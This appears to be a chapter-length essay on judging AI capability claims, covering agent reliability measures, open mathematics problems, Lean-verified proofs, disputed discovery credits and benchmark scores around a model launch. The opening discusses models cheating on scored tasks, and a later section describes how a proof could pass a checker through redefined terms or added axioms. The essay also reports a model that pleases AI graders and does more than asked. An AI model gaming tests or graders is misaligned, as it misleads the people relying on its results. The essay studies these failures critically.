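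For someone who wants the work done, a cheated attempt is a failure, because a program that only appears to run fast is no use to its owner. If the model mostly cheats on tasks it can't do honestly, excluding cheated attempts removes its likely failures and makes it look more capable than it is. This is a problem even if the question is what the model could do when it tried, which is how Harding and Sharadin define a capability and would otherwise be a reason to exclude them. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run those tasks again. Until then, the evaluator should publish the number of cheated attempts alongside the horizon so that readers can decide how to count them.

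If cheating counts as success, the success rate measures how often the model can satisfy the scoring program by any means. A developer who plans to use that program for training would want to know this rate.

### Reliability in agents

An agent is a model that takes a series of actions, such as looking up an order and then issuing a refund, and an early mistake can ruin the later steps. Small error rates compound over many steps, as they did with the moves in the Tower of Hanoi. At 97% accuracy per step, an agent has just under a 50% chance of completing 23 steps if its errors are independent and it never corrects one. It can do better than this if it tests its work, or worse if it builds on a false assumption.

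Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline. The agent has to follow the company's rules and use tools to change the records, and a program compares the final records with the correct ones. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

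If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so GPT-4o's failures were also concentrated in certain tasks. It could do some tasks nearly every time. Even so, a shop manager who had watched the agent succeed once at each kind of conversation would have greatly overestimated how many kinds it could handle reliably.

Barres and colleagues made the simulation more realistic in 2025 by letting the customer act as well. In technical support for a telephone company, for instance, the agent may have to talk the customer through changing a setting on their phone. Agents did considerably worse when they had to guide a customer than when they controlled everything themselves. An agent's success rate in a test where it controls everything may therefore be a poor predictor of how it will do with real customers.

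Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that reliability includes not just consistency but also whether an agent copes with small changes to the task, whether its failures are predictable and how much damage they do. They found that recent models had become much more capable but only slightly more reliable. Predictability deserves more attention, because an agent that fails 5% of the time but flags most of those cases may be more useful than one that fails 3% of the time with no warning.

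### Which rate answers which question

One success in ten attempts is enough for a discovery such as a new proof, because mathematicians can check the proof and the failed attempts use up only computing time. The right measures here are pass@k and the work needed to recognise the success.

The same is true of some dangers. If a model can break into a computer system on 10% of attempts, an attacker who can keep retrying needs only 22 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A safety team that reported only the 10% average, or a pass^k close to zero, would badly understate the risk. But if each failed attempt carries a 20% chance of detection, and detection ends the attack, the attacker's chance of success falls to about 36%. Evaluators should therefore choose k according to how many attempts a real attacker could make.

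Delegating work to a model requires more than occasional success. Suppose a task takes an employee an hour and a model succeeds at it one time in ten. If the employee can check the model's result in five minutes and redoes the task whenever it is wrong, the average time is 5 + 0.9 × 60, or 59 minutes, which saves one minute per task. If checking takes longer than six minutes, using the model wastes time. At a success rate of 80%, the average with a five-minute check falls to 17 minutes, so the model is useful even though it fails one time in five.

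When nobody checks a model's output, the cost of an error matters more than the time saved. A model that reads scanned invoices with 97.8% accuracy will get about 22 in every 1,000 wrong. A firm might accept that if each error costs a few cents, but not if an error sends a large payment to the wrong account. If the errors are mostly in handwritten invoices, the firm can send those to a person and leave the rest to the model. The firm has to check every invoice or accept the losses if the errors are scattered at random.

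All of these rates depend on what counts as success. The blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants, tends to do more than asked, and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. The post draws on the blogger's impressions and users' reactions, with no count of successes and failures. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded at the release that the company had more work to do on making its new models "nice to work with".

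Misunderstandings of this kind are hard to detect in an exam about coffee mugs, because the question leaves little doubt about what the user wants. A firm considering delegating work to Astra could instead give it 50 real requests from last month, several times each, and have the people who made the requests judge the results.

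## Claimed solutions to open research problems

When a model correctly solves an open problem, contamination is a much smaller worry than it is with a benchmark, because the model can't copy an answer that nobody has found. *About FrontierMath* (2026), which introduces a set of unsolved problems that the research institute Epoch AI gives to models, describes such solutions as an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics.

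An announcement may leave readers unsure whether the solution is correct or new, which system produced it, how much people helped, and how many other problems the model failed to solve. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao raised several of these points in a 2026 lecture, objecting that people announce their successes and not their failures.

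A claimed solution can be easy to check even when the AI's contribution remains unclear. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge published a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions and said he had found it using Claude Fable 5. The conjecture states that polynomial maps of a certain kind can always be reversed. The counterexample is a list of formulas, so anyone with algebra software can check that the map is of the right kind but sends two different points to the same place. The formulas don't show how much Alpöge contributed.

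### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps an online catalogue of them. It has 1,217 entries, of which 652 were unsolved when Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) appeared.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, called this a serious misrepresentation. "Open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained the solutions. Weil deleted the post. Sébastien Bubeck, lead author of the 2023 report on GPT-4, had also publicised the finds after joining OpenAI. He acknowledged that they came from the literature, and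 said they were still valuable because searching the literature is hard.

Bubeck had a point, because an old paper may state a result in different notation or prove it on the way to something else, and specialists had missed these proofs. But finding a proof is a different capability from inventing one, and the announcement claimed that the model had done the latter. Asking Bloom first could have prevented the mistake.

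Later cases were less clear-cut. In January 2026, OpenAI and Harmonic said their systems had solved an Erdős problem, but some mathematicians thought the solution resembled earlier human work, according to TechSpot. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum from copying a known proof to recombining known techniques, which can be legitimate research. They add that it can be hard to tell where a given solution falls.

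The history of a problem helps in judging what an AI's solution shows about its capability. Many of the Erdős problems that AI solved were obscure and had been forgotten until Bloom's site made them popular, and small changes to well-known techniques were enough to solve them. If dozens of experts have worked on a problem for decades, it is less likely that a published solution has gone unnoticed or that an obvious trick will work.

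### A list fixed in advance

Bloom had criticised the use of his catalogue as a test of AI because its problems vary so much in difficulty and importance. For FrontierMath Erdős, he picked the 68 open conjectures he thought most interesting and difficult. He included a problem only if a person's solution to it would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

Adamczewski, who works at Epoch AI, and Bloom gave each of five models one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures. An attempt ended after $300 of computing or 72 hours. The models had no internet access or human guidance, but they could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

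Each of Astra's two solutions is a remarkable result. Because the list of problems was fixed, we also know that Astra solved only 3% of them. The whole run would have cost about $20,000.

Epoch AI then let Astra try again, often with more money and with changes to the harness. Across all its attempts, Astra solved five of the 68.

| Problem number | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of the cheapest success |
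|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The costs in the last column add up to $1,586, so Epoch AI could have advertised Astra by truthfully announcing that the model had solved five important open problems in runs costing less than $1,600 in total. The full cost, which included 172 failed attempts at 56 other conjectures, was over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved.

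The repeats also show that Astra's benchmark score was not a fluke. It solved problems 74 and 126 every time, always for less than $300, while every solution to the other three cost more than that. If Epoch AI ran the benchmark again, Astra would probably solve two problems again. Bloom's first impression was that the six disproofs of problem 74 used three distinct arguments, which would make it unlikely that Astra was reciting something.

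Problem 1, for example, is about sets of positive whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums. Both {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} have this property, but the second has a smaller largest number. Erdős asked in 1931 how small the largest number can be. He conjectured that in a set of n numbers, it is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that no such fraction exists, but its proof gives no estimate of how many numbers a set needs for its largest to fall below a given fraction of 2ⁿ.

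Astra disproved this conjecture during the benchmark run, but Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count the result because it went over budget. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so they had calculated the cost of the run using GPT-5.6 Sol's rates. Astra's prices were about twice as high, which put the disproof at $405. The correction isn't perfect, since Astra had planned its work around a budget that looked larger than it was. Still, the score is more believable because they applied the rule even to the most famous result on the list.

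The list reflects one mathematician's taste, and seven of its problems are about Sidon sets. It is therefore a poor guide to how well Astra would do in geometry or statistics.

### Announcements that report only successes

A month earlier, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had presented "a selection of ten results" from an internal version of Astra, each solving or making substantial progress on a long-standing problem. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total. Willison (2026) read the figure as a limit per problem, and said that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

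On either reading, the $2,000 is comparable to the $1,586 above, not to the $220,000. The model solved half the problems if OpenAI tried 20, but only one in 200 if it tried 2,000. The success rate matters a great deal to a mathematician deciding whether to pay for a run on her own problem, though it doesn't affect whether the ten proofs are correct.

People also worked with the model to write the manuscripts, and the model then translated the arguments into a form that a computer could check.

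### What a machine-checked proof certifies

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. A proof in Lean spells out every step, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. The kernel can check a proof hundreds of pages long even if no person has read it.

A model might produce a proof that passes the checker without proving the conjecture, for instance by redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial or by adding the conclusion as an extra axiom. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore used Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator checks that the statement and all its definitions match a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again. A proof that passes can be wrong only if there is a fault in the kernel,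 in Comparator or in the sealed-off environment used for the check. Epoch AI expects such false positives to be extremely rare.

Lean's kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2, but Lean's natural numbers include zero. If someone writing the theorem in Lean leaves out the condition that the numbers are positive, then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and Lean will correctly accept a disproof of the misstated theorem.

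Milder mismatches are common. Tsoukalas and colleagues had run a proof-writing agent on 353 formal statements taken from Erdős problems before FrontierMath Erdős, and it settled nine. All nine proofs were valid, but according to Adamczewski and Bloom, they covered seven problems, and the agent had unambiguously solved only four. Whether it had solved one of the others depended on which meaning of "density" Erdős had intended, and in another it had settled two parts out of three. For FrontierMath Erdős, volunteers and Google DeepMind had already written 50 of the 68 statements in Lean, and AI wrote the other 18. Bloom reviewed those, and Epoch AI asked for further expert review because errors may remain.

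Requiring a Lean proof can also hide a model's ability. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, the written proof was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to prove a deep theorem missing from Lean's library. A model with a good argument could easily use up its budget formalising it. Astra's score of two out of 68 therefore includes only problems it could both solve and formalise for $300.

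### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians have wondered whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can, in a finite time, develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for a solution.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that such a breakdown can happen, and published a written version and a Lean formalisation. Quanta Magazine reported that 10,000 agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians had found the proof, and that the Lean check gave other mathematicians confidence in the result.

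Outside experts can start checking a Lean proof like this one by reading its formal statement, which is far shorter than the argument. Clay's official description of the Navier–Stokes problem allows an outside force to act on the fluid, as long as the force and the starting flow are smooth and fade quickly enough at a distance. A Lean statement that dropped one of those conditions could be much easier to prove and would not win the prize.

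The day after the announcement, The Rundown AI noted that there was no confirmation of independent acceptance or of recognition by the Clay Institute. Clay's rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, so it can't award the prize before September 2028, and its silence until then is not evidence against the proof. For now, the Lean check is the strongest public evidence that the proof is correct, and it is strong evidence if specialists agree that the formal statement is the right one.

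Credit for OpenAI's claimed Navier–Stokes solution is disputed. Scientific American reported that the method came from two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The night before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster posted that he and Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, had used the method to produce a singularity in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Many in the field regard that as a step towards Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress in the previous week and adopted the same method for Navier–Stokes. OpenAI says it began work on 1 September, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

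The allegation is unproven, but it matters for judging the agents' capability as well as for assigning credit. Choosing a method that will work can be the hardest part of a problem like this one. If OpenAI's mathematicians told the agents which method to use, the agents did something easier than if they had picked it from the literature themselves. The proof would be the same in both cases, but the prompts and the agents' records from the first days would show who chose the method.

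OpenAI attributes the Navier–Stokes proof to an unreleased model "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra. Astra formalised and verified the result, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. Formalising a proof of this size is impressive, but it is a different ability from finding one. OpenAI's president had just suggested that Astra might be AGI, so a reader could easily credit the proof to Astra and take it as support for that suggestion.

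### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by the same unreleased model. TNW reported that many came with Lean proofs, and that OpenAI had warned that the others could contain errors. The release included a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem.

Like any other new paper, a manuscript without a Lean proof still needs a referee to check it, and there are now hundreds of these manuscripts at once. Models are good at writing arguments that look right, so polish is a poor guide to whether an argument is sound. Specialists will probably read the most famous claims first and may never get to the rest.

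The size of the release doesn't reveal a success rate, but Bloom's list helps to estimate one because OpenAI didn't choose the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October, and that OpenAI's release included many of those solutions. The release therefore covered at most a quarter of the list by then. This share isn't comparable to Astra's 3%, since OpenAI may have spent far more than $300 per problem or not tried them all. It still suggests that the unreleased model is a real advance on Astra, and that OpenAI had not yet solved most problems of this calibre.

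### Anthropic's enzyme discovery

Biology has no equivalent of Lean, so a disputed discovery is harder to assess. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously unknown biological system in jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. Its scientists had set agents to search genetic databases for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them down to the 20 most promising. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. Anthropic named the system ART and said its scientists had given only high-level direction.

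Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times article republished by The Irish Times, gives his account. He came across the enzymes in 2022, and a 2023 patent filing that covers them lists him as a co-inventor. His group had not published its findings, but it had used Claude for years, and he had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about the system. He worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. The reporters reviewed messages and figures that seem to show Claude was extensively involved in his research.

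Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biologists had no access to them. Mestre concedes he can't show that Anthropic took his work. He now thinks it more plausible that prior knowledge and human direction played a larger part than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

Mestre has the better case for priority. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that Anthropic acknowledged earlier research had identified the enzyme. Anthropic claimed to have discovered only the pattern of repeats around it. Mestre says his group found those repeats more than a year ago, and another scientist, Seth Shipman, told the reporters that many in the field knew of these systems.

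But a rediscovery can take as much ability as a discovery if the second finder had no access to the first one's work. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, offers some evidence that Claude had no such access. Their records of the sessions show Claude recognising the repeats while reading the raw DNA, and they traced this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated sequences. This is good evidence that Claude noticed the pattern in the data, but weaker evidence about why it was looking closely at that enzyme, where prior knowledge would have helped. Patent applications normally become public after 18 months, so Claude might have learned about the enzymes from the 2023 filing without anyone misusing a private conversation.

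The scientists' contribution is also unclear. They chose the family of enzymes to search, gave the agents five examples, and asked for "interesting new examples", but they didn't publish their exact prompts. Repeating the search with a model trained before Mestre first used Claude would be a fair test, if a model that old were good enough to do the search. Anthropic could also report what became of the other 19 candidates.

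Nobody yet knows what the system does. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it might be a new mechanism for editing genes, but no experiment has shown this, and no journal has reviewed the work. So far, Claude has found an unusual pattern worth investigating.

### Research without a fixed target

In the enzyme search, Anthropic chose which find to announce. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, fixed two research questions beforehand and reported both results. The questions came from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other looked for a way to detect when the data in a table have changed so much that a model may no longer be reliable. An agent received each paper's central question without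 the paper, and the researchers who had written the paper graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in an open-source harness called OpenClaw. It had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, and extra computing power for experiments. On a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave the persona paper a 2 and the other paper a 1, both clear rejections.

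The agents handled the engineering well. They searched the literature, repaired machines that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. They overcame every technical obstacle except one bug in the harness, which the researchers patched. Before the runs, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

The agents' first ideas were reasonable too, and resembled the original authors' early ones. The agents went wrong when an idea failed. In the persona run, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. In the other run, the agent tried a few ways to detect the change, found that they didn't work, and wrote a paper arguing that no such method could. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap".

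AI reviewers had warned the agents about many of the same faults. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. They were honest, though, and gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness to check whether OpenClaw had caused the earlier failure. This agent found better data but also failed to make a new contribution, and it used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days.

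Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which they disclose. More importantly, no person attempted the questions under the same conditions. The original research took months, so a good researcher's work might also have been rejected after six days, though she probably wouldn't have stopped early with half her budget left. The results predate Astra, so they can't show what the newest models would do.

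### From solving problems to doing research

In the First Proof project, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe, mathematicians contributed ten problems that they had solved in their own research but never published. The organisers gave these to four AI systems, and expert referees passed at least one answer to seven of the ten. The answers were unpublished in both this project and Kirgis and colleagues' study, so contamination can't easily explain why the systems did so much better than the agents in that study. The fields are different, and requiring only one of four answers to pass is a lenient standard. Still, a likely reason is that a mathematical problem specifies exactly what would count as a solution, whereas the agents had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer the question.

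This difference is one of degree. Proving a hard theorem usually requires inventing intermediate statements that nobody has supplied, and the mathematician Daniel Litt has written that finding these is often much harder than proving them. Astra's solutions to open problems are therefore evidence of some ability to choose its own targets. But a false step in a proof eventually fails, and Lean flags it immediately, whereas a badly designed experiment still produces numbers. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study wrote whole papers based on such numbers.

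A model's success on open mathematical problems is good evidence that it can help with other research where a dependable check exists, such as finding a faster algorithm. It is much weaker evidence that the model can choose a worthwhile question or recognise that a project has failed. Kirgis and colleagues admit that they don't know how much of the work at AI companies requires this kind of judgment. If most of it consists of improving numbers that a program can measure, their agents' poor judgment may slow those companies down less than the two rejections suggest.

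## Independent checks of models announced as general intelligence

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a model called o3, and two of its scores set off speculation about AGI. One was on ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize's first set of puzzles. The solver works out from a few pairs of coloured grids the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. GPT-4o had scored 5% on these puzzles and o1-preview 18%, according to R&D World, while o3 scored between 75% and 88%. The other score was on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematical problems. Unlike the open Erdős problems, these have known answers, which were unpublished. GPT-4 had solved less than 2% of the problems, and o3 solved just over 25%.

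ARC Prize warned that passing its test "does not equate to achieving AGI", because o3 still failed some very easy puzzles. For comparison, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the benchmark's private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. OpenAI had also trained o3 on some of the public practice puzzles, and Gary Marcus wanted to know how the model would have done without them. The puzzles are meant to test how well a solver handles something new, so practising on the same kind of puzzle, though not cheating, makes a high score weaker evidence of that ability.

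The FrontierMath score had a different problem because OpenAI had funded the benchmark. In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch AI complained online that mathematicians who wrote problems for the benchmark hadn't known about the funding. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had apparently told Epoch AI to keep it quiet until the day o3 was unveiled. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions but had promised not to train on them. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the promise. But the main attraction of FrontierMath was that no model could have seen the problems, and readers now had to trust that OpenAI hadn't trained on them.

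When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI measured its score on FrontierMath at about 10%. Epoch AI used a newer set of problems than OpenAI had, and OpenAI may have allowed the model more computing power. ARC Prize said the released o3 was a different model from the one it had tested in December. GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025) called the shortfall somewhat moot because OpenAI's smaller o4-mini already did better than o3 on that test. That is reasonable from a customer's point of view, but anyone who took OpenAI's 25% to describe the product was wrong for four months, even if the score was accurate for the version and settings OpenAI used.

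### What Brockman and Huang said about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that people would probably look back on this period as when AGI arrived, and added, "I think it might be about this model" (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, soon afterwards said that "AGI has arrived."

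Neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, as the AGI Society pointed out a week later. Brockman was giving a personal opinion. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that OpenAI doesn't officially call Astra AGI, and in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman leaves users to decide. No test can refute such an opinion until someone says which test would count. Both men also had a commercial interest, since OpenAI sells Astra and NVIDIA sells the chips such models run on.

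OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." The company has a test that comes fairly close to this definition, GDPval, which uses tasks from 44 occupations. But the blog Tech Trenches pointed out that OpenAI left GDPval out of the scores it published with Astra.

### OpenAI's own results

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* contains the scores that the company did publish, and compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and with models from Anthropic and Google. A selection of these scores shows how uneven the gains were.

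| Test | Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best model from another company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Scientific work with typed computer commands | 64.6% | 22.4% | 52.6% |
| AutomationBench | Business tasks across several programs | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 74.1% | 72.7% | 73.8% |
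| LifeSciBench | Life sciences | 60.3% | 59.9% | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Very hard academic questions | 57.2% | – | 65.0% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Average over many tests | 61.2 | 60.9 | 65.7 |

Astra nearly tripled Sol's score on Terminal-Bench Science but scored about the same on LifeSciBench. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the last two rows, in which an Anthropic model is ahead. It also called Astra the best model for software engineering, although Claude Fable 5 is slightly ahead in its table on both versions of the coding test FrontierCode. Those gaps are under half a point, so it is fair to call these results a tie.

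Outsiders can't check all of this. Several of the tests are internal to OpenAI, including the one for hallucinations, false statements that a model makes up. The demonstration clips in the announcement are edited excerpts, according to a footnote. The announcement also includes praise from companies that build products on OpenAI's models. The head of applied research at Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, said Astra approached legal work as a discerning lawyer would. He has probably seen more legal work by models than almost anyone, but he didn't say how many documents he had checked or how many were bad.

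The most informative comparison in the announcement is between two tests of computer security. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. OpenAI was concerned that models' training data might have included those flaws, so it built a second version from flaws found between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on the second version, and Sol's score fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, so contamination may not explain the whole drop. Even so, the 39.0% is a much better guide to how Astra would do against a flaw discovered next month, and the opening paragraph of the announcement gives only the 100%.

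### Three evaluators, three verdicts

ARC Prize was impressed by how Astra learned the games in ARC-AGI-3 with either of the two harnesses. It called the model "a noticeable step-function change" in capability, but said in the same post that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The games have fixed rules and a definite goal, but most of what people learn to do at work has neither. According to TNW, ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

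Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models for buyers, was much less impressed. Astra scored 61 on the firm's Intelligence Index, the same as Sol after rounding and behind Claude Fable 5.1 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. At maximum effort, Astra also cost about 75% more per task than Sol.

Epoch AI gave Astra a record score on its Capabilities Index, according to MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks*. So within days of the release, a reader could find credible evidence that Astra was a major advance, that it was no better than the previous model, or that it was the most capable model yet.

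Artificial Analysis then released a new version of its index the day after Astra's release, with harder tasks and more private questions, and another, version 4.3, on 7 September. In the announcement of version 4.3, Astra tied for first place with Claude Fable 5.1, both on 53. Astra hadn't improved in four days, and its score fell from 61 to 53 because the firm had changed the questions, not because the model had got worse.

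### How the choice of tests changes the ranking

An index is a weighted average, so the choice of weights can change which model ranks first. In OpenAI's table, Astra scores 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science to Claude Fable 5.1's 52.6%, and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam to Fable 5.1's 65.0%. Two weightings of these tests, neither of them mistaken, put different models ahead. Astra leads by 60.9 to 58.8 if the tests count equally, and Fable 5.1 leads by 60.9 to 59.7 if Humanity's Last Exam counts double.

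By late October the index had reached version 5.0. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes nine tests in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), with each category worth a quarter of the total. There is no reason to think that demand for intelligence divides equally among these categories, and a law firm would want a different split from a laboratory. The index is also mostly in English and based on text, so it doesn't measure whether a model can follow a film.

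Even two tests of professional work can give opposite results. After Astra's release, Artificial Analysis found that the model had gained about 80 points over Sol on a test of long office projects and lost roughly as many on GDPval-AA, its own version of OpenAI's occupational test. These points are on the Elo scale, which is used for chess ratings. On the usual version of that scale, an 80-point lead means winning 1/(1 + 10^(−80/400)) of the comparisons, or about 61%. So judges would prefer Astra's work to Sol's about three times in five on the office projects, but only about two times in five on GDPval-AA.

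GDPval-AA is the outside test closest to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, and Astra scored lower on it than an earlier model. That makes the absence of a GDPval score from OpenAI's launch more awkward. OpenAI may have had an innocent reason for leaving it out, such as work on a new version, and it did publish results on an internal successor in November. Version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis index also leaves out GDPval-AA, while another test of knowledge work counts for 15%.

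Epoch AI's index is built differently. It fits a curve to the scores of many models on many benchmarks, roughly of the form

score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a controls how sharply scores rise with capability. The curve flattens near 100%, so the last few problems on a test count for more. If FrontierMath were the only benchmark, a rise from 83% to 97.6% would increase C about three and a half times as much as a rise from 50% to 64.6%, though an ordinary average would treat them both as 14.6 points. A model that finishes off a hard mathematics test while standing still on office work can therefore do better on Epoch AI's index than on a plain average. I​n practice the index combines many benchmarks, which dilutes the effect of any one of them.

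OpenAI's internal test gave Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2%, down from 12.2% for Sol, while Artificial Analysis gave it 51%, down from 92%. Artificial Analysis looks only at the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. A model that answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly, gets 15 wrong and declines the other 15 is wrong on 15% of the questions, but its hallucination rate on this measure is 50%. Both tests found a large improvement, and that agreement is more informative than either rate.

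### The scores that changed on launch day

OpenAI published its announcement shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September, took it down, and put it back later that afternoon. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared copies that the Internet Archive had saved and found that several scores had changed. The last column below comes from a copy of OpenAI's page from 5 September, after Forlini's article appeared.

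| Score | 3 September, 2:23 p.m. | 3 September, about 5:20 p.m. | 4 September | 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucinations (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Sol, hallucinations (lower is better) | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83.0% |
| Sol, recent ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

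For a while, the page showed Astra leading Fable 5.1 in mathematics by 19.6 points instead of 9.8, and this was the version online when most readers could first open it. OpenAI told Forlini that most tests have noise of a few percentage points and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. Noise of a few points doesn't explain a fall of nearly ten. The percentages fit a test of 41 problems, so Fable 5.1's score had apparently dropped by four problems and then been restored in two steps.

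Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who study AI at Stanford, raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test under different conditions to get the highest score. They said a company could do this very quickly and that it was good for marketing. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads research on benchmarks at Snorkel AI, found the score changes unsurprising. He said the exact version of the model, its computing allowance, the harness and the grading are typically all still changing in the last days before a launch, which changes the scores. He would like companies to state what changed whenever they revise a score.

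The copy from 5 September favours Chen's explanation, because all five figures in the table had returned to their original values. Among the changes that lasted, Astra gained 0.2 points on a coding test, and two Anthropic models gained between one and two points on a medical test. A company rerunning tests to make its product look better would presumably have kept the better results. It looks more like several teams sent in numbers from different runs and nobody checked them against each other. The exception is ARC-AGI-3, where OpenAI replaced the 98.6% in its draft for journalists with the higher of two results and kept it.

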